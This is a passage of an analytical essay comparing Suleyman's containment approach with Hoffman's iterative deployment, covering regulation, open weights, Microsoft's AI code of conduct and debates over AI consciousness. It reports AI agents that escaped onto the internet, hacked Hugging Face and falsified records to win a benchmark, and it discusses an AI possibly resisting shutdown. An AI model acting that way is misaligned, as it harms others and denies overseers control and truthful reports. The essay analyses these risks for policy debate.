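The therapy question shows why those audits matter to his approach. Hoffman guessed that chatbots had probably prevented more suicides than they had caused. Raskin replied that only the companies could find out, and that they had a reason not to look, since finding harm would create liability. (Raskin disclosed that he and colleagues had been expert witnesses in suicide cases against OpenAI and Character.AI.) Iterative deployment can correct only the faults that somebody finds and reports, so a duty to look for them has to come before the evidence of harm that Hoffman usually wants regulators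 to wait for.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Suleyman and Hoffman agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

| Question | Suleyman | Hoffman |
|---|---|---|
| Does useful technology spread? | Almost always, as it gets cheaper and easier to use | Yes; if people can create a technology, they will |
| Can the world coordinate? | With immense difficulty, but it has to | Rarely, and less often as the technology gets more powerful |
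| What does a failure cost? | Possibly a catastrophe | Usually a painful period from which society learns |
| What does delay do? | It buys time to build controls | It prolongs suffering and favours less careful developers |
| What follows? | People must make containment possible | Constraint alone can't work, so build something better and correct it |

Suleyman never proposed relying on constraint alone, so Hoffman's conclusion is less of a refutation than it looks. Suleyman's ten steps include technical research and a role for critics who build AI themselves. Hoffman's remarks about coordination wouldn't surprise him either, since he and Bhaskar had already written that containment doesn't look possible. The two disagree mainly about how bad a failure would be. People have to keep looking for a way to prevent failure if a single one could be final, even when the odds are poor, but they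 can reasonably put most of their effort into building and repairing if failures are survivable.

Hoffman acknowledges that AI could pose very large risks. When Liedtke asked him about the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, Hoffman said he compares most risks with the risk of driving to the airport, but that people should put more energy into protection and steering if a danger might be existential. Steering works by correcting errors, though, so it doesn't protect against the ones that can't be corrected.

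Open-weight models are the clearest example. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Hoffman told the Council that he was a "massive open source advocate" who had spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software. But he said that model weights differ from software code, because publishing them doesn't help outsiders check for faults and lets them alter a model to explain how to make anthrax. He wanted developers to evaluate models carefully before publishing them.

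This exception to learning by release is sensible but large. Somebody has to judge in advance which mistakes would be irreversible and have the power to stop releases that could cause them, which is already a form of containment. When Goldman interviewed Hoffman, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just published a strong model that anyone could download. Hoffman believed that DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train it, and he expected many more small models to be made this way. He said the main concern was whether criminals or terrorists could easily retrain such a model, and that there was no test data on this yet.

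Hoffman's idea is that a better future crowds out worse ones, which might reduce the number of mistakes that matter. This is plausible for fraud and many cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same models as attackers. It's less convincing for a new pathogen, since AI may design a vaccine quickly but people still have to make it and get it to everyone.

Containment is weakest where it depends on cooperation. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes an even more demanding task than he had in his book. He writes that people would have to contain a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, before anyone even dealt with bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers". He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. He also describes a collective action problem, in which less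 safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than safe ones. His remedy is coordination among companies and governments, starting with a willingness to be open. But he gives little reason to expect this coordination, and Hoffman's objection to pause letters also applies here, since careful developers would hold back while others went ahead.

Suleyman could reply that partial containment is still worth having. Only a few companies can train the largest models, so rules for those companies would cover the most capable systems for a while. Hoffman partly supports this point. He told the Council that export controls on chips slow China down without stopping it, which is the kind of delay Suleyman wanted from choke points. But a delay falls short of the permanent control that Suleyman says a self-improving system would need.

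They also disagree about how much control is enough. Suleyman calls for "provable, robust" containment. Hoffman told Raskin that people should improve control but that complete control was an illusion, since programmers had had little success proving that even ordinary software works correctly. He prefers to ask whether each proposal makes a bad outcome less likely. That is a better way to choose among practical measures, but it doesn't set a limit on how much remaining risk is acceptable. Suleyman's standard does, and applying it might mean not building superintelligence at all. He accepts this possibility, writing that people need to consider paths away from superintelligence as well as towards it.

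### Critics of *Superagency*

Kirkus Reviews called the ideas in *Superagency* industry-friendly and its arguments weak. In one passage, Hoffman and Beato compare regulating language models with laws against robbery, which make muggings rarer but can't prevent them all. The reviewer thought the two fields were too different to compare. The comparison seems fair in that no rule removes all risk, but it doesn't show that AI needs less regulation, since robbery laws are worth keeping even though muggings still happen.

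A critic writing for People Matters raised a more serious objection, that Hoffman and Beato say too little about how people can keep meaningful control of systems they understand less and less. Suleyman treats keeping control as the main problem. Hoffman usually answers that people gain control by taking part in developing and using AI. Taking part can teach them what a system does for them, but not necessarily how it works or what it will do in an untried situation.

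At the Council event, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions prevent it, and asked Hoffman which institutions he would build. Hoffman said that concentrated wealth was older than industry, and that an Uber driver has the same iPhone as Apple's chief executive. Like the nearly identical comparison Suleyman made in 2023, this leaves out ownership. Hoffman gave a better answer when he turned to institutions, proposing partnerships between government and companies in which auditors would check what developers do and the government could demand to see the results.

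He also said that people from the industry have to help design the rules, because academics generally don't understand AI at the scale companies build it. He is partly right, but that makes independent auditors more important. Hoffman, however, had suggested in an earlier answer that companies use "your own auditors".

Raskin objected to the historical argument. He said the most outdated belief in AI was that humanity can muddle through because it always has. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the industrial revolution, which brought great benefits but also child labour, lead poisoning and rainwater contaminated with lasting chemicals. He thought the same performance with AI would earn an F. Hoffman agreed that people need to do much better this time and said AI could help them. AI could do this by speeding up medical research or spotting faults in other systems, for instance,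 but only if the help arrives before the serious damage, and Hoffman didn't explain why it would.

### What each man means by "humanist"

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced a new team at Microsoft to build what he calls *humanist superintelligence*, meaning very capable AI designed to serve people and stay under their control. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) reported that Simonyan, his co-founder at Inflection, would also work on it, and linked the move to Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI and its wish to catch up with competitors. In his essay, Suleyman rejects the idea of a race. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to do so, but he had argued for containment well before Microsoft hired him.

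Suleyman plans to build systems for particular fields, with real limits on their autonomy, instead of one system that beats people at everything. He insists that developers should avoid harm first and then accelerate. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that he says solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20% for the best doctors. He argues that specialised systems like this are easier to contain. However, MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, so a narrow medical product can still depend on a broad model that someone has to control. Another of his examples, a personal companion that helps anyone learn, work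 and feel supported, is hardly narrow.

Hoffman had used the word "humanist" ten months earlier in *Superagency*. The book's *techno-humanist compass* is a general direction: people should develop technology that increases what they can do, individually and together, and adjust course as they learn. He thinks humanism and technology belong together because people have always changed themselves through their tools. On stage in 2024, he had similarly told Suleyman that a more human future can't just mean preserving what people have been for thousands of years.

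Suleyman uses "humanist" mainly to mean that humans stay in charge. He writes that "humans matter more than AI" and wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain", which fits his comparison of AI with a species. Hoffman is mainly concerned with what people are able to do. The two ideas often lead to the same product, and both men want medical AI that many people can use. But if an AI agent ran a small business by itself for months and the owner was delighted, Hoffman would probably see this as a success because the owner could now do more, while Suleyman would still worry about the agent's autonomy. If a government allowed only a few hospitals to use a powerful diagnostic system, Suleyman might accept the limit as a reasonable precaution, while Hoffman would point to the patients who went without it.

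Hoffman and Suleyman also draw opposite lessons from the speed of AI. In the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman asks whether people should slow the arrival of systems that could replace them entirely. He answers that their urgency should match the pace of change, because they can protect human agency only by helping to build the technology. Suleyman wants developers to deal with the harm before they speed up. He also asks who gets to judge whether developers are working for humanity or for AI. He doesn't answer, though for Microsoft's new team the judge was largely Suleyman himself.

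## 2026: existential risk, slowing down and AI rights

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies themselves began to call for slower development. Hoffman acknowledged existential risk more plainly than before but still argued against pauses. Suleyman wanted the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, and he spent much of the autumn arguing that developers must not train AI to think of itself as conscious.

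### Hoffman from January to June

In January Hoffman said on the Masters of Scale episode *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage* that he constantly met people who wanted everyone to pause until they had sorted out some particular problem. He asked whether they really expected eight billion people to stop. He compared AI development to rowing down rapids, where people can steer the boat but can't keep it still. Hoffman exaggerates what a pause requires, because only a few companies train the most powerful models and the usual proposals would apply only to them.

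His views on regulation hadn't changed much either. He wanted a legal safe harbor for AI medical assistants, and said regulators could work out an acceptable number of errors only once people were using the assistants. He also called Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to new data centers "stupid", and said that people who blamed AI for higher electricity prices hadn't yet made their case.

In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns. A few days later Hoffman called this "broadly bad news" in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. He saw no principle behind the decision and no explanation for singling out Anthropic, and he suspected that the government's earlier quarrels with the company had played a part. But he granted that the worry about the models' hacking abilities had some credibility, and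 he said government should intervene when necessary against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Hoffman has money in Anthropic, so he had a reason to dislike the decision, but his complaint is still a good one. When asked in 2023 whether he would want regulation under an administration he opposed, he answered with a joke. In June 2026 he answered that he accepts the power to withdraw a model but wants predictable rules for using it. Suleyman's containment needs the same rules, because companies and voters are unlikely to support a shutdown power for long if they think officials use it to retaliate.

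Hoffman also told Masters of Scale why he wasn't standing again for Microsoft's board. He said that Manas AI, the drug discovery company he co-founded, had begun to propose molecules its chemists found exciting, and that he would rather be a founder than "a governance person". He expected to remain a director until the end of the year. When Suleyman criticised Anthropic that autumn, Hoffman was therefore both a director of Suleyman's employer and an investor in Anthropic.

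### Amodei's proposal and Hoffman's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and check that development is responsible.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
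3. Democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving them this access. Amodei proposed a slower pace, not a pause, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

Hoffman (2026) responded four days later in *AI for All Americans*. Three years after he and Suleyman had dismissed talk of an AI takeover, he wrote that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is complicated. He called Amodei's plan a serious attempt to combine technological leadership with safety, and welcomed the agreement of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He applauded their ideas and commitments but thought they had left out how ordinary Americans would benefit. If companies and governments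 can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, he argued, they can also negotiate how it will improve people's lives.

He calls his alternative a "dual mandate", under which America should spread prosperity widely and keep its lead in AI while also keeping its people safe. For example, he wants local governments to bargain in public over whether a company may build a data center and what the community gets in return. He blames data centers for a 20% rise in electricity costs in places like New Jersey and criticises people who deny the connection, though he had doubted it himself in January.

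Hoffman places himself between extreme accelerationists and extreme decelerationists. He describes the accelerationists' belief as "speed is safety", which is awkwardly close to his own earlier argument that innovation is safety. He now adds that people who want speed rarely offer to pay for the damage and have little to say to a worker who loses a job in 2027.

Hoffman objects to a moratorium for the same reason he objected to pause letters: power would shift to less accountable developers, including hostile countries such as China. Part of this objection also applies to the plan he applauds, because a slowdown among democracies gives everyone else time to catch up. He could reply that a leader who slows down may stay ahead, while one who stops will eventually be overtaken. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how large the lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up.

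By December, Hoffman sounded less friendly to slowing down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reports that he still didn't want anyone to slow down. At a Fortune conference on 7 December, Hoffman said that people often hope to predict the future perfectly by slowing down, and that "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities."

The two statements are compatible, because someone can doubt that a slowdown improves forecasts and still support one for other reasons, such as giving evaluators time to test a model before its successor arrives. Amodei's case doesn't require perfect prediction either. But Hoffman's remark is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, his preferred way of learning about AI. If developers learn from watching people use each model, a longer gap between models lets them learn more before they release the next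 one. Hoffman is probably most enthusiastic about the evaluators and the cooperation, and willing to tolerate a slower pace if the companies agree on one. That is weaker support for slowing down than his applause in September suggested.

### Suleyman on coordination and Microsoft's code

Suleyman came closest to replying to Amodei on 14 September, when he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "now's the time" for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety. He said this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. In 2023 he already wanted audits of the size of companies' latest models. Disclosure would help with a slowdown, because no company can trust its competitors to keep to an agreed pace without knowing what their models can do. But a company could disclose everything without slowing down, so his call for coordination doesn't amount to support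 for a slowdown.

On the same day, Microsoft published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft code for its own models that it opened to public consultation. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the code would require Microsoft's AI to communicate in ways people can understand and never to resist correction or shutdown. The AI would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if it completed its task. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft plans to use the code from 2027.

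The code turns Suleyman's idea of humanist superintelligence into rules for training. It also includes the principle, quoted by the writer John Battelle, that people should reject any technology "that cannot remain within human control". If Microsoft follows this, it will have to abandon some systems that would make money. But a company can require its AI to accept shutdown without knowing whether the AI will do so under pressure. Someone has to test that, preferably the outside evaluators rather than Microsoft's own staff. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) points out that the code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, and Microsoft has relied on OpenAI's technology for years.

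Suleyman spoke at the same conference as Hoffman, on 7 December, and explained why he thinks this is urgent. He predicted that AI would outperform people at many or most digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. This is slightly more cautious than his February forecast to the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most computer work within 12 to 18 months. He also says that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system" (Lichtenberg 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). He concluded that safety, alignment and containment come first and called this "the only thing that matters".

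He then said that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the most advanced models because being at the frontier is very expensive. Staying behind can save a company money and let it learn from its competitors' mistakes. But it does little for containment, because the leaders move just as fast and Microsoft reaches the same capabilities a few months later. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is holding back or can't keep up.

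### Should AI think it might be conscious?

Suleyman published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) on 16 September, the same day as Hoffman's essay. In it, he accuses Anthropic of making its AI harder to control. He mainly criticises the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman also objects to how Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3. The company interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog after it asked to keep sharing its reflections.

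Suleyman told the December audience that the control problem would become "much, much more difficult" if an AI considered how it felt about a shutdown command before obeying it. The AI might then have a reason to refuse, and the people in charge would depend on how it weighed that reason. A year earlier, in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) had also warned that users would come to believe in AI consciousness so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. If many people thought that switching off a system was cruel, governments would find it harder to do even when they had the technical means.

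This is a plausible prediction about what training will do, but Suleyman's best example doesn't test it. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents working on a benchmark coordinated through more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, and falsified records of what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them, which might well have been worse. But the agents did all this just to get a high score, so AI can escape control for reasons unrelated to its rights. A better test would compare otherwise identical models, some trained to be unsure about their own consciousness and some trained to deny it, and see which more often resist correction.

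Suleyman also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. He says the company trains Claude on speculation about its inner life, then takes Claude's repetition of it as a sign that Claude may have one. He is right that such statements are poor evidence, but denials are too, because a model that Microsoft trained to say it has no feelings would say so whether or not it had any.

He therefore needs a different argument that AI isn't conscious, and he bases it on biology. He thinks consciousness probably evolved to keep bodies alive and may arise only in living ones, while language models have no body to keep alive. He concedes in the essay that the science isn't settled. He was firmer in December, when he proposed the capacity to suffer as a working definition of consciousness and said that suffering requires a biological pain network. When his interviewer brought up research showing that models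 can form internal patterns that work somewhat like pain, Suleyman replied that these patterns don't exist in biology.

That definition makes some of his other statements less open-minded than they sound. On 1 November he published another essay warning developers not to build conscious superintelligence. According to *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, he wrote that anyone with evidence that AI is conscious must disclose it to the public immediately. A week later Landymore reported that he would consider rights for AI if he saw such evidence. But if only a biological pain network can suffer, no finding about ordinary software could count as evidence. He would have to say what would change his mind before critics could take the offer seriously. That month he and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also discussed whether much greater intelligence would help people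 understand themselves, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*.

Anthropic's position is more modest than Suleyman sometimes makes it sound. The company describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain" and doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. Suleyman said on stage that Anthropic lets Claude leave a conversation if it feels offended or upset. Lichtenberg notes that, by Anthropic's account, the company gave two models this ability for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse, mainly as exploratory work on possible AI welfare. The case for such precautions is that they have little downside if Claude feels nothing and are important if it does. Suleyman answers that the downside is not small, because the precautions teach a powerful system to expect protection.

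Battelle (2026), in *On Suleyman’s Conjecture*, sides with Suleyman on AI rights but points out that Anthropic is a major competitor of Microsoft, which makes the attack look partly commercial. Battelle also reports the opposing argument that denying rights to intelligent machines could provoke a conflict that humans would lose. So each side thinks the other's policy will produce rebellious AI, and neither has shown much evidence. A developer may not have to choose between them, since it could leave the question of consciousness open and still train a model to accept shutdown.

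Consciousness didn't come up in Hoffman's long interviews in January and June. In June he talked about AI from the user's point of view and advised young people to treat it as "my tool, companion, car". But he was relaxed about giving it a larger role. He imagined an AI pitching him a business that it would run itself, with other AIs perhaps deciding whether to invest. He said keeping humanity at the center means giving it "a good role", not necessarily keeping it where it has been historically. Suleyman would worry about the autonomy of an AI running a business even if everyone agreed that it felt nothing.

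### The attacks on French supermarkets

In October, attackers made refrigerators heat up in supermarkets across France. France blamed a cyber unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. In December, Hoffman cited the attacks as an early sign of the "cyber hurricane" he expects in 2027. Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman had no inside information but thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models with the safety limits removed. If Hoffman is wrong about that, the attacks are weaker evidence about AI, but they are still a useful example of how each man would deal with this kind of threat.

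Hoffman wants AI development related to cybersecurity to continue, with most of the computing power and effort going to defenders, who could use AI to find weaknesses in equipment before attackers do. This could work well where a manufacturer can fix a fault quickly and send the repair to every customer. Refrigeration equipment is probably a harder case, because shops keep it for years and may not have anyone responsible for its software. Hoffman acknowledges a similar problem with chips. He said the encryption built into them will be the slowest part of the internet to repair, because hardware is harder to fix.

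Suleyman's containment would have to start earlier. Applied to this case, it would require several things:

- Developers would test a model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights, including after someone has removed its safety limits.
- A regulator could stop the publication of a model that failed.
- Governments would agree on similar rules, so that attackers couldn't simply download a model from another country.
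- Companies that rent out computing power would watch for large-scale misuse and cut it off.

The first two measures might have kept the model from the attackers if its developer had to obey them. They come too late for any model that people have already copied. The third is the hardest, as Hoffman has long argued, and a government that sponsors attacks has no reason to sign. Even a good agreement might only delay a state that can train its own models, though a delay would give defenders time to make repairs.

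Microsoft's code wouldn't have helped here. A model that never resists human control is safer for its owner, but in an attack like this one, the attacker controls the model. The argument about AI consciousness doesn't matter here either, because the attackers needed only a capable model that followed their instructions.

The two men's remedies are compatible. Hoffman already accepts part of Suleyman's, since he wants developers to evaluate open-weight models before publishing them. If Hoffman's guess about the French attacks is right, the attacks are a reason to make that evaluation compulsory. Defenders would still need more AI to counter the models that attackers already have.
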